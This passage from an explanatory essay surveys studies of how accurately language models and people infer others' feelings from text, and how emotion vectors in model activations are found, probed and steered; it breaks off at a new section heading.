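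The result suggests that GPT-4 had detailed information about how colours look to people. Kawakita and colleagues had access only to its answers, however, and they leave open whether its internal representations of colour resemble those of humans. They could not say how much of the information came from text, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on images. When they gave colour patches to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, the match was slightly worse than with the codes. The participants came from an English-speaking region, and the model had probably learned mostly from English, so the agreement might be weaker for speakers of other languages. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones might do better.

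Researchers could study feelings in the same way, by asking people how different grief is from loneliness, irritation or calm, and some have begun to map how emotion concepts are related inside language models. Daniel could learn from a good map, more exactly than from books, how grief compares with feelings he has had. If Ruth's ratings differed from most people's, he could also see how grief is unusual for her. But the map would be the same whether she was grieving or only tired on a given evening, so Daniel would still have to work out which it was from what she wrote.

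## How accurately models read people's feelings from text

A language model that receives "I'm fine, just tired" has to work from the words, as Daniel did. To measure how well a model does this, researchers compare its answers with emotion labels that people have given the same texts. The labels usually come from readers, so they record what readers think the writer felt, which may not be what the writer actually felt. In GoEmotions, a widely used collection of Reddit comments, outside readers chose the labels from 27 emotion categories plus "neutral".

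### From agreeing with readers to agreeing with writers

Suppose there are only two labels, "upset" and "not upset". Readers agree with the writers about 60 messages out of 100, and a model agrees with the readers about 80 of the same 100. How often the model agrees with the writers depends on which 20 messages it labels differently from the readers, so its accuracy is not necessarily 80 per cent.

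If the readers were wrong about all 20, the model is right about those and about the 60 that the readers got right, which makes 80. If the readers were right about all 20, the model is right about only 40. If it departs from the readers equally often whether they are right or wrong, it loses 12 of their 60 correct labels and corrects 8 of their 40 mistakes, which leaves 56. In general, if *a* is the model's agreement with readers and *b* is the readers' agreement with writers, the model's agreement with writers lies between

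|a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|

and equals ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) if the errors are independent.

With more than two labels, the range in this example is still 40 to 80 per cent. The figure for independent errors drops to between 48 and 56 per cent, because a model's label can differ from a reader's wrong label and still be wrong.

A model might match writers more often than it would if its errors were independent of the readers' errors, because it might correct careless labels. It might also match them less often, if it shares the readers' misunderstandings and adds errors of its own. We can't tell which from its score against readers' labels. Readers may also agree with writers much less than the example assumes. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' labels for their own service messages with those of three outside annotators. Agreement averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's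 alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### How well people do

The American psychologist William Ickes developed a way to score how accurately people guess each other's thoughts and feelings, by comparing the guesses with what each person reported. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in detail. In one version, two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Each then watches it again and guesses what their partner wrote at every point where the partner stopped it.

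Independent judges compare the guesses with the reports. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, they gave 0 points for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content. The score is the percentage of available points earned. If Ruth recorded 20 thoughts, Daniel could earn up to 40 points, so a score of 20 per cent would mean 8 points. He might get these from four guesses with essentially the same content as Ruth's thoughts, or from eight with similar content.

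Ickes told Bye (2011) in an interview that strangers average about 20 per cent and close friends about 30, against a baseline of about 5, and that scores seem to have an upper limit of around 60. Epley, in *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want*, quotes Ickes as putting close friends and married couples at up to 35 per cent. But couples don't always score higher than strangers. The men in the couples study averaged only about 20 per cent for their partners' thoughts. Still, knowing someone seems to help. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* cites a 1992 experiment in which male friends read each other's thoughts better than strangers did, and similar dispositions didn't explain the difference.

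These scores are low partly because the test is hard. Daniel has to work out what Ruth is thinking about as well as how she feels. In another method, observers continuously rate how pleasant or unpleasant a person's feelings are, and researchers compare their ratings with the person's own. Hodges and colleagues mention a study that used both methods and found no correlation between the two scores, so "empathic accuracy" may refer to more than one ability.

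A model that reads text can't see a person's face or hear their voice, but this may matter less than it seems, because words are the most useful of the usual cues. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) reports that people who only hear a conversation do about as well at Ickes's task as people who also see it. People who read a transcript do worse than listeners, but better than people who see the video without the words.

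### Models against the person's own report

None of the following studies of models used Ickes's scoring, so we can't compare their results with his percentages, but they include their own human readers or raters.

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who labelled their own posts using the GoEmotions categories. For each post, the researchers recruited three readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three who differed on at least two of these. They also gave the posts to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

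They scored the answers by F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of a reader's labels that the author also chose, and recall (R) is the share of the author's labels that the reader found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If Ruth labels a post "grief" and "love", and a reader chooses "grief", "anger" and "fear", precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. Macro F1, the version used here, is the average of each emotion's F1, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

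The models scored 0.40, the similar readers 0.32 and the dissimilar readers 0.28. The models found more of the authors' emotions than the similar readers did (recall was 0.50 against 0.29), but the emotions they named were no more likely to be correct (precision was 0.38 for both). The similar readers did at least as well as the models on grief, sadness and curiosity.

Part of the models' lead may come from the researchers' use of majority votes, which discard any emotion that only one of three readers noticed. For at least half of the posts, the dissimilar readers' vote matched none of the author's labels, although individually those readers scored almost as well (0.28) as the similar ones (0.30). The models generally agreed with one another more than the readers did, so voting probably lowered their scores less.

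Li and colleagues asked authors which emotions they believed their posts expressed. Someone who wrote a cheerful post while grieving could therefore correctly label it "joy". The study measures how well outsiders identify what authors think they expressed, which is probably easier than identifying what the authors felt.

Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, come closer to felt emotion. They asked 1,000 people in the United States and Britain to describe a recent event that had mattered to them emotionally, with a chatbot's help in assembling the story, and to report what they had felt. Five strangers read each of 500 of the stories and guessed the teller's emotions. Six models did the same for the full set. The two strongest compare with the human readers as follows:

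| Measure | Human readers | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions, F1 averaged by story | 0.564 | 0.630 | 0.639 |
| Negative emotions, F1 with all labels pooled | 0.543 | 0.614 | 0.621 |
| Positive emotions, F1 averaged by story | 0.615 | 0.556 | 0.490 |
| Positive emotions, F1 with all labels pooled | 0.525 | 0.517 | 0.535 |
| Error in negative intensity (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.251 | 0.237 |
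| Error in positive intensity (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.210 | 0.213 |

Both models did better than the readers at naming negative emotions and judging how strong the feelings were, but the models tended to miss hope, gratitude and inspiration. Sun and colleagues conclude that models are weak on positive emotions. That conclusion depends on the measure, since the readers' advantage disappears when the labels are pooled. The comparison is also inexact because the human scores cover only half of the stories. The readers were strangers doing a short paid task, so the result doesn't show that a model would read Ruth better than a close friend would.

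Sun and colleagues also tested whether models could explain the emotions they named. According to appraisal theory, emotions come from how a person evaluates an event, including who they think was responsible and whether they think anything can be done. The models were worst at predicting the tellers' evaluations of responsibility, control and certainty. Adding the teller's own explanation to the story improved these predictions. Adding a model's own explanation instead made the model worse at naming negative emotions, lowering F1 by 0.103 for GPT-5.2 and 0.055 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' explanations often used exaggerated emotional language. Telling people to imagine someone else's perspective didn't make them more accurate either, so extra reflection may be a poor substitute for information from the person.

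El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, studied valence and arousal in speech. One collection, MuSE, contains 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes, and the speakers rated their feelings straight after each one. The other, IEMOCAP, contains acted conversations. The researchers used 2,411 short segments that the actors had rated later, while watching themselves on video. The measure was the concordance correlation coefficient:

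CCC = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here s_xy is the covariance of the two sets of ratings, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure counts it as an error if an observer always rates people two points too cheerful. It is 1 for identical ratings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows how well speakers' own ratings agree with those of outside raters and of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI that received only the transcripts.

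| Compared with the speakers' own ratings | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| MuSE, outside raters | 0.350 | −0.179 |
| MuSE, gpt-oss-20B | 0.336 | 0.039 |
| IEMOCAP, outside raters | 0.781 | 0.561 |
| IEMOCAP, gpt-oss-20B | 0.399 | 0.242 |

On the monologues, the model judged valence about as well as the outside raters did, and neither could judge how activated the speakers felt. On the acted conversations, the model did much worse than the raters, perhaps because the segments averaged only 11 words. But the raters' high scores there are weaker evidence than they seem of reading the actors' feelings, because the actors rated themselves while watching a recording and so were partly judging from the outside too.

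El-Tawil and colleagues also used gpt-oss-20B to rate how significant each monologue was to its speaker. The model's agreement with speakers on valence rose to 0.8 for the most significant monologues and was near zero for the least significant. This suggests that models may read people best when people are talking about something that matters to them. But the same model judged both significance and valence, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its significance ratings by hand. The most significant monologues may also have expressed the most extreme feelings, happy or unhappy, and feelings that differ widely are easier to rank.

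### Tests with an agreed answer

Emotional intelligence tests don't depend on anyone's report of their own feelings. A typical question describes a situation and asks what the person in it probably feels, or what would help. The designers set the correct answer by consulting experts or by taking the answer most people give. For example, a question might say that Maria's mother died in the spring and that Maria has just found a recipe in her mother's handwriting. The correct answer would be grief, and Maria is fictional, so she can't report that the recipe amused her instead.

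Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), among others, have given language models tests of emotional intelligence. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) used standardised psychological tests of empathy and found that models were strong on cognitive empathy but scored well below people on affective empathy. A high score on such a test shows that a model can work out which feelings usually go with which situations, but not whether it can tell when a particular person feels something else.

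The two abilities are only weakly related in people too. In *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*, Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023) tested 101 people, many of them in helping professions. Skill at recognising emotional expressions barely predicted how well they could infer what someone describing a bad experience was thinking and feeling. The study used faces and voices, so it is only indirect evidence about written tests.

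Experts may also be poor judges of how a particular person felt. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared outsiders' judgements with support seekers' own reports of whether they had felt understood, accepted or cared for. Crowdworkers' ratings matched these reports better than trained experts' ratings did, with median agreement of 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts, where 1 is perfect. The experts may have been better judges of good technique, but the support seekers weren't reporting on technique.

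### Asking for fewer categories

A model's score also depends on how many emotions it has to choose from. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, asked seven small open models to label 36,308 GoEmotions comments. In different conditions, the models chose from all 28 categories, from seven broad ones such as joy and fear, or from positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. These are the macro F1 scores for four of the models:

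| Model | 28 categories, no list given | 28 categories, list given | 7 categories | 4 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.089 | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.219 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.201 | 0.242 | 0.335 | 0.351 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.155 | 0.250 | 0.347 | 0.413 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.168 | 0.289 | 0.366 | 0.409 |

When the models had no list of categories to choose from, between 19 and 49 per cent of their answers matched no category. For example, the smallest model answered "Positive Emotional State" to a comment that readers had labelled "love".

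The higher scores for fewer categories don't show that the models are better at broad judgements. Calling a nervous comment "fear" is an error with 28 categories but correct with seven, where nervousness is grouped under fear. When Iyer and colleagues converted the models' 28-category answers into the four broad classes, five of the six larger models did at least as well as when they chose from the four classes directly. Broad categories are enough for judging whether Ruth feels bad, but not for deciding whether Daniel should apologise or offer his condolences.

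When choosing from the full list, the six larger models had an accuracy of only 21 to 26 per cent. A program that always answered "neutral" would have an accuracy of about 35 per cent, because that share of the comments is "neutral". But its macro F1 would be only about 0.02, since it would score zero on the other 27 categories. Macro F1 has its own weakness, because it gives "grief", which has only 39 comments, the same weight as "neutral", which has 12,823.

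All of these labels came from human readers. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, took their labels from another model, Qwen3-32B, which had also rewritten or invented many of the texts. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with those labels 77 per cent of the time. In Iyer and colleagues' study, which used a similar set of seven categories, no model agreed with human readers more than 44 per cent of the time. The labels may not explain the whole gap, because the texts also differed and Zhang and Zhong balanced their categories. Even so, the 77 per cent figure mainly measures one model's agreement with another on texts that often express emotion unusually clearly.

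### Feelings that are hard to read

Ruth's message is harder to read accurately than most of the texts in these studies, because she doesn't want Daniel to know how she feels. The people in Sun and colleagues' study had agreed to describe an emotional event, and the people whose posts Li and colleagues studied had chosen to post. The customer service chats are more like Ruth's message, since customers sometimes reported annoyance for messages that the annotators read as neutral. People are also poor at spotting deliberate deception. Epley cites a review of hundreds of experiments in which people told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

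People's words sometimes reveal feelings that their faces don't. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had 20 people talk to a humanoid robot that ran on GPT-4. The participants tended to look serious even when they reported positive feelings, and GPT-4's analysis of their words was more reliable than software that read their faces. But the participants weren't trying to hide their feelings. When someone is, knowing their habits probably helps most. Daniel may have learned that "just tired" usually means Ruth is upset, but a model that has never seen her other messages couldn't have learned this.

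Irony is difficult for a related reason. In Li and colleagues' study, outsiders best understood the posts that named their emotions outright, with words such as "happy" or "thank you". An ironic writer uses the same words to mean the opposite. Li and colleagues' example is "I love morning classes", which could express pleasure or annoyance. They don't report separate scores for ironic posts, so a decent average could hide poor results on them.

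We know less about how well models read people from other cultures, because both studies that used written accounts recruited only in English-speaking countries. Hodges and Kezer asked 326 White American students to infer the thoughts of nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. Students who made more stereotypical guesses were more accurate, although the researchers had expected stereotypes to mislead them. This may be because the stereotypes were less negative than the researchers had feared. Students whose guesses stayed close to what the men were saying also did better. A model could do well on average by relying on generalisations about a group and still misread anyone who didn't fit them. In Li and colleagues' study, telling the models an author's age, gender and race made little practical difference.

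Feelings also change during a conversation. Ickes's method tracks these changes, but most of the scores for models are based on one set of labels for a whole text. The speakers in MuSE gave one rating per monologue, so a model that detected a speaker cheering up halfway through would not score higher for it. Dragut and colleagues had GPT-4 assess people's feelings every three turns, but the participants reported theirs only after each conversation. A better test would have users reread a chat and record what they felt at each message, as Ickes's participants do with the tape.

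### How far to trust the person's report

Even that test would depend on people remembering their feelings and being willing to report them. Li and colleagues found some labels that looked spurious, but kept them because nobody could verify what the writers had felt. Other writers had labelled clearly emotional posts "neutral", perhaps because they were careless or felt less than their words suggested. Support seekers' ratings of how understood they felt clustered at the top of the scale, perhaps out of politeness, which leaves little variation for an observer to match. People may also report their feelings differently straight after speaking than after watching the recording.

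The arithmetic for readers and writers also applies to models. Suppose people correctly report whether they are upset 90 per cent of the time, and a model agrees with their reports 80 per cent of the time. The model could be right about whether they are upset anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Even a model that was always right would agree with only 90 per cent of the reports.

Self-report is still the best single standard for felt emotion, because the person usually has evidence that nobody else has. But it is least reliable when people are hiding something from others or from themselves. Researchers relying on Ruth's report that evening would have marked a model's answer of "grieving" wrong. A private report a few weeks later might have shown that the model was right, although her memory of the evening might have changed by then.

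## How language models encode emotions

A model's answers show how often it names the right emotion, but not how it arrives at the name. To find out, researchers look for patterns in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Sofroniew and colleagues looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for a separate direction for each of 171 emotion words, including "grief-stricken" and "tired".

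### Finding an emotion vector

They found each emotion's vector in four steps:

1. They had Claude write short stories about a character who feels the emotion. There were 100 topics, such as two siblings inheriting their grandmother's house, and 12 stories per topic, which makes 1,200 stories for each emotion. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the feeling had to come across through what the characters did, said and thought.

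2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

3. They averaged these results over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.

4. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions in which its activations varied, and removed those directions from each vector. They removed enough of them to account for half of the variation in the neutral text.

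In symbols, if μ_e is the average activation for emotion e, the third step gives

v_e = μ_e − (1/171) Σ_k μ_k

and the fourth gives

ṽ_e = v_e − UUᵀv_e

where the columns of U are the neutral directions and UUᵀv_e is the part of the vector that lies along them. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, use nearly the same formulas for two small models from the Qwen2.5 family. They subtract the average of the *other* emotions, which changes a vector's length but not its direction.

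Suppose a layer computed only three numbers per token and there were only three emotions. Suppose also that neutral texts differed mainly in the third number, perhaps because it rose with sentence length.

| Emotion | Average activation | Minus the overall average (2, 2, 4) | Neutral direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | (4, 0, 5) | (2, −2, 1) | (2, −2, 0) |
| Calm | (0, 1, 3) | (−2, −1, −1) | (−2, −1, 0) |
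| Anger | (2, 5, 4) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |

Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings hold without the fourth step, but it made a large difference in the Qwen models. At the layers Khan and colleagues studied, a single direction accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in neutral text. They measured how well the vectors picked out comments expressing the right emotion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the neutral directions raised the average score from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger one.

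### Reading and steering with a vector

To use a vector as a probe, researchers measure how far an activation h extends in the vector's direction:

z_e = (h · ṽ_e) / ‖ṽ_e‖

Here ‖ṽ_e‖ is the length of ṽ_e. If a new message produces the activation (5, 1, 9) in the three-number example, its score for grief is (5×2 − 1×2 + 9×0)/√8, or about 2.8. It scores 1.0 for anger and −4.9 for calm, so the probe's prediction is grief. Dividing the score by the length of h gives the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1.

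Steering adds some of the vector to the activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ (ṽ_e / ‖ṽ_e‖)

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value pushes the activation away from the emotion. In the example, steering towards grief with α = 0.1 changes (5, 1, 9) to about (5.7, 0.3, 9). This formula scales the change to the length of each token's activation, as Khan and colleagues do, while Sofroniew and colleagues use the average length at that layer. Unlike a probe, which only reads the activation, steering can change the model's reply.

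### Do the vectors track meaning?

A vector made from sad stories might respond only to words that are common in sad stories. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote 12 everyday messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog died that morning after 14 years. In another, someone who has been out of work for 18 months has just received an eviction notice. The researchers measured the activations at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the model's reply begins. The messages generally activated the vectors for the emotions they implied.

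All 12 messages also activated the "loving" vector, even the one from a user who was furious with a coworker. The researchers connect this with the model's tendency to reply empathetically, so activations at that position may partly reflect the reply the model is about to give.

These messages are a fairly easy test, because the researchers wrote each one to fit a particular emotion, and phrases such as "eviction notice" are strongly associated with distress. A more convincing test changes the meaning while keeping almost all of the words. In one such test, the researchers varied only the dose of a drug in a message. In another, they wrote two versions of a message about a tenth wedding anniversary, one saying the marriage had lately been "really hard" and the other "really good". The rest of the message, about a party with friends and live music, was the same. While the model processed the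 shared words, its early layers showed almost no difference between the versions, but in the late layers the "happy" vector remained more active when the marriage was going well.

The researchers tested negation by comparing statements in which users said they were feeling an emotion with statements in which they said they were *not* feeling it. At the emotion word, the early layers activated the emotion's vector about equally for both statements. By the late layers, its activation had fallen to near zero for the negated statement but was still strong for the other. At the colon before the reply, the difference appeared only in the later layers. The researchers conclude that early layers mostly encode the emotional associations of individual words, and that later layers combine them with the context.

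A program that only counted emotional words would fail these tests, so the vectors seem to track what a message means. But Ruth's message means only that she is fine and tired, so sensitivity to meaning isn't enough to detect her grief.

### How the vectors are arranged

Vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the 171 vectors into ten groups, one group contained sadness, grief and melancholy, and another contained anger, hostility and frustration.

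They also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for 26 per cent of the variation among the vectors and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15 per cent and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. Ratings from a study of people were available for 45 of the emotions. Across these, the first component correlated with rated valence at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66.

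The two components together leave 59 per cent of the variation unexplained, so the vectors can also encode differences that valence and arousal don't capture, such as the difference between fear and anger.

Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this arrangement particularly surprising. They expected that a simple embeddings model, which turns text into lists of numbers, might give a similar result for their stories or even for the emotion words alone. They treated the arrangement as a "sanity check" on the vectors.

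*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) supports their suspicion. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories, and extracted the 171 vectors from a model that had not been trained as an assistant. Their arrangement was similar, with a correlation of 0.72 for valence. He then found much of the same geometry, except for arousal, in the model's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers it starts from before it uses any context. A model could therefore represent the relations between emotion concepts well without being able to follow a conversation. The tests with negation and shared wording are better evidence that it uses context.

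Arousal has been harder to reproduce than valence. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67, about the same as in Claude, but only with all 171 emotions and only in late layers, so he doesn't count it as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) tested two other open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with stories written by each. The correlations for valence peaked at 0.76 and 0.83. For arousal, they reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but stayed below 0.21 with Apertus's. Valence was strong in Gemma's early layers and collapsed later, while in Apertus it was absent at first and emerged around the middle layers.

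Researchers often check what a vector means by looking at the tokens that activate it most. Hollowell warns that this check can easily mislead, because at least 52 per cent of his vectors peaked on tokens that play a structural role in the text and don't express a concept.

### From invented stories to human writing

Claude wrote the stories from which the researchers extracted its emotion vectors, so the vectors might partly reflect how Claude writes about emotion. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) also started with artificial text. They took neutral sentences that had been rewritten to express various emotions and found the main directions in which a model's activations for them differed. They then checked whether eight collections of human writing produced similar patterns in Llama, OLMo and Ministral models. The collections included English tweets, Hindi short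 stories, French texts for children, and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

For each emotion, the researchers compared the average activation for the human texts with the average for the artificial ones. The cosine similarities averaged between 0.83 and 0.94, depending on the model, and were about as high for the other languages as for English. They conclude that the models have a shared emotional subspace, meaning a small set of directions that encode emotion across languages and kinds of writing.

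Reading the emotion of a single text from this subspace is much harder. Simple classifiers trained on the artificial texts' directions and tested on human writing had an average accuracy of only 39 to 47 per cent, though this was above chance. Averaging over many texts removes their individual peculiarities, but someone who wants to know how Ruth feels has only her one message. The distances between emotions also varied more than the averages suggest. In one OLMo model, about half of the layers severely stretched or compressed them.

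Reichman and colleagues also found that the main component resembled valence. The second looked more like dominance, or how much control a person has, and the fourth seemed to resemble arousal. They named the components by looking at how the emotions were ordered along them, and called the likeness to psychologists' scales "surface-level". Valence is the most consistent finding across all these models, and the order of the other dimensions seems to depend on the model, the texts and the method.

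Iyer and colleagues found a similar emphasis on valence in the activations of their seven open models. When an algorithm grouped Reddit comments by their activations, without using the emotion labels, the comments divided most clearly into two groups, roughly positive and negative. Grief and sadness were among the 11 pairs of emotions, out of 378, most often grouped together in every model, though the collection has few comments labelled "grief". The activations also held finer distinctions. Classifiers trained on them recovered the 28 labels with macro F1 scores of 0.36 to 0.40, compared with at most 0.29 for the models' own answers.

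### When a probe does better than the model

Zhang and Zhong compared probes with models' answers more directly. They trained small neural networks to identify one of seven emotion categories from each model's final layer, and also asked the model to name the emotion.

| Model | Accuracy of the model's answers | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.0% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.0% | 75.1% |
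| Qwen3-4B | 76.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.7% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | 77.2% |

Zhang and Zhong think the small models' activations contain much more information about emotion than their answers show, and that larger models can put most of it into words. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the probes because they learned from a large set of labelled examples, while the models received only an instruction. Another language model supplied the labels, so a probe could also score better by learning that model's labelling habits.

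Probes worked best in the middle or later layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 14 per cent before the first layer (chance for seven categories), 74 per cent a quarter of the way through, and 78 per cent at the halfway point. The chance result doesn't conflict with Hollowell's finding about embeddings, because Zhang and Zhong's probes read only the last token, and before the first layer that token contains no information about the earlier words.

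How easily researchers can read an emotion from a model's activations also depends on the prompt. In the smallest model that Iyer and colleagues studied, the activations matched the emotion labels better when the prompt asked for the emotion than when it contained only the comment. Some of the structure in the activations may therefore appear because the model is preparing to name an emotion, which it wouldn't usually do in a conversation.

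### Information that a model doesn't use

Even when a probe can read information from one layer of a model, later layers may not use that information.

Khan and colleagues, for example, asked their two Qwen models, which have 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), whether tweets were positive or negative. They then trained a classifier that combined each model's answer with its activations' scores on eight emotion vectors. For the smaller model, this raised accuracy from 85.9 to 92.1 per cent, so the activations evidently contained information about the tweets that was not fully reflected in its answers. The improvement was smaller for the larger model, and inconsistent when the researchers applied the same classifiers to product reviews.

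To test whether the models used any of the emotional information, the researchers removed it:

h′ = h − βQQᵀh

The columns of Q are seven perpendicular directions that span the eight emotion vectors. Seven are enough because the eight vectors add up to zero, so any one can be computed from the other seven. The number β sets how much to remove, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1.

Removing all the emotion directions lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 percentage points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one. Removing seven random directions lowered it by less than one point, but this comparison isn't fair. Removing the emotion directions disturbs the model more, because activations extend further along them than along random ones. In the larger model, removing the emotion directions changed 8.1 per cent of the activations' energy (their squared length), compared with 0.35 per cent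 for random directions.

The researchers therefore reduced β for each tweet until both removals changed the activation by the same amount. They repeated this with 50 random sets of directions on 600 tweets.

| Accuracy on tweets | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 87.17% | 87.50% |
| Random directions removed | 86.39% | 87.04% |
| Emotion directions removed, same energy | 84.00% | 85.94% |
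| Extra loss, in percentage points | 2.39 | 1.10 |

The extra losses amount to about 14 and 7 tweets out of 600. On sentences from film reviews, they were only 0.66 and 0.57 points. The researchers made eight comparisons, and a few could have looked significant by chance, so they applied a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The losses on tweets remained significant, but those on film reviews did not. Another method gave a range of plausible values for each loss, and that range excluded zero only for the smaller model on tweets. The researchers call both analyses exploratory, partly because they had already looked at the tweets in earlier work.

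The models may use emotional information more than these small losses suggest, because the researchers had to leave most of the emotional component in place to match the random removals. Reichman and colleagues also found that a large share of the neurons in each layer of a Llama model responded selectively to particular emotions. If the Qwen models are similar, they could make up for much of what was removed. The full removals may better show how much the models rely on these directions, but the disturbance itself could cause some of the resulting loss.

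It is also unclear whether the models were using anything specifically emotional. Khan and colleagues calculated the direction that best separates the average positive tweet from the average negative one, and found that 57 to 59 per cent of it lay within the emotion directions. Random directions contained about 1 per cent or less. Removing the emotion directions therefore also removes much of the difference between positive and negative tweets. A model might depend on that difference without using any distinction between emotions such as grief and anger.

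### Do the vectors represent emotions?

Iyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who says a model "represents" an emotion should specify whether they mean that probes can read it, that it organises the model's activations, or that the model uses it. This recommendation fits well with the conditions that a representation must carry information, be used, and be capable of error.

The vectors clearly carry information about emotions in text. These are mostly expressed or attributed emotions, since the labels came from instructions to write a sad story, from readers of Reddit comments, or from another model. None of these experiments compared activations with what a writer reported feeling.

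The evidence that models use these directions is more mixed. Khan and colleagues also steered their models towards positive emotions, which made the models more likely to call a text positive. The effect was larger than that of steering along any of 50 random directions. But they point out that this shows only that the models are sensitive to such changes, not that they normally rely on these directions. Removing the directions is a better test of reliance, and it gives modest evidence of reliance in one task. Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments on Claude's replies and choices provide stronger evidence that emotion vectors can affect behaviour.

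Researchers have done the least to test for error. Harding proposed correcting what an activation encodes to see whether the model's mistake goes away. Reichman and colleagues did nearly the reverse by training a small network to shift a model's activations towards a chosen emotion. For English texts, this raised Llama's rate of naming that emotion from 9 to 83 per cent, which suggests that a wrong activation can produce a wrong answer. However, they trained the network to make the model name the chosen emotion, so the network may have learned to change the answer without changing how the model interpreted the text.

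Whether an activation counts as wrong also depends on its function, as with the leaking thermometer. Developers train a language model to predict text, so an emotion vector's function is presumably to track whichever emotion helps with that. If the "grief-stricken" vector doesn't activate when Ruth writes "I'm fine, just tired", it may accurately reflect her words but miss her grief. Missing it would make the model's predictions worse only if her grief affected the text that followed, for example if her next message said that she had been crying over a recipe.

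## Whether the encoded emotion belongs to the user

Suppose Ruth writes to a chatbot instead of to Daniel, and the model's "sad" vector activates. The model may be encoding that Ruth is sad, that someone she mentioned is sad, that her situation is a sad one, or that the reply should sound sad. The activation shows that sadness is relevant at that point, but not whose sadness it is. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' transcripts, for example, a user writes that everything is terrible, and the "sad" vector is strongly active while Claude replies that it is sorry.

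### The user's message and the reply

A sad message usually gets a gentle, rather sad reply, so sadness measured in the model could reflect either one. The researchers therefore wrote eight messages in which the user's feeling would differ from the tone of a fitting reply. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about. In another, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. Each message ends with "What do you think?" The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the full stop before that question and at the colon before the reply.

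The readings at the two positions correlated at only 0.11. If the model had simply carried the user's mood over into its reply, the correlation should have been much higher. The "loving" vector rose at the colon for all eight messages, even the one from a user who complained that Claude's last response had wasted their time.

The researchers then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. These averages correlated at 0.87 with the readings at the colon and at 0.59 with the readings at the user's full stop. The readings at the colon therefore seem to reflect mainly the tone of the coming reply.

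The three correlations only just fit together. If the readings at the full stop (F) and the colon (C) correlate at 0.11, and those at the colon and in the reply (R) at 0.87, the remaining correlation has an upper limit:

r_FR ≤ r_FC r_CR + √((1 − r_FC²)(1 − r_CR²)) ≈ 0.10 + 0.49 = 0.59

Reaching that limit would require the reply's readings to be almost exactly a weighted mixture of the other two. That seems unlikely with real data, so the 0.11 may come from a different selection of readings. The main result probably doesn't depend on this, but eight messages is a small sample.

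The test shows that the model encodes different emotions at the two positions, but not that the emotion at the end of the user's message is the one the user feels.

### A dangerous dose

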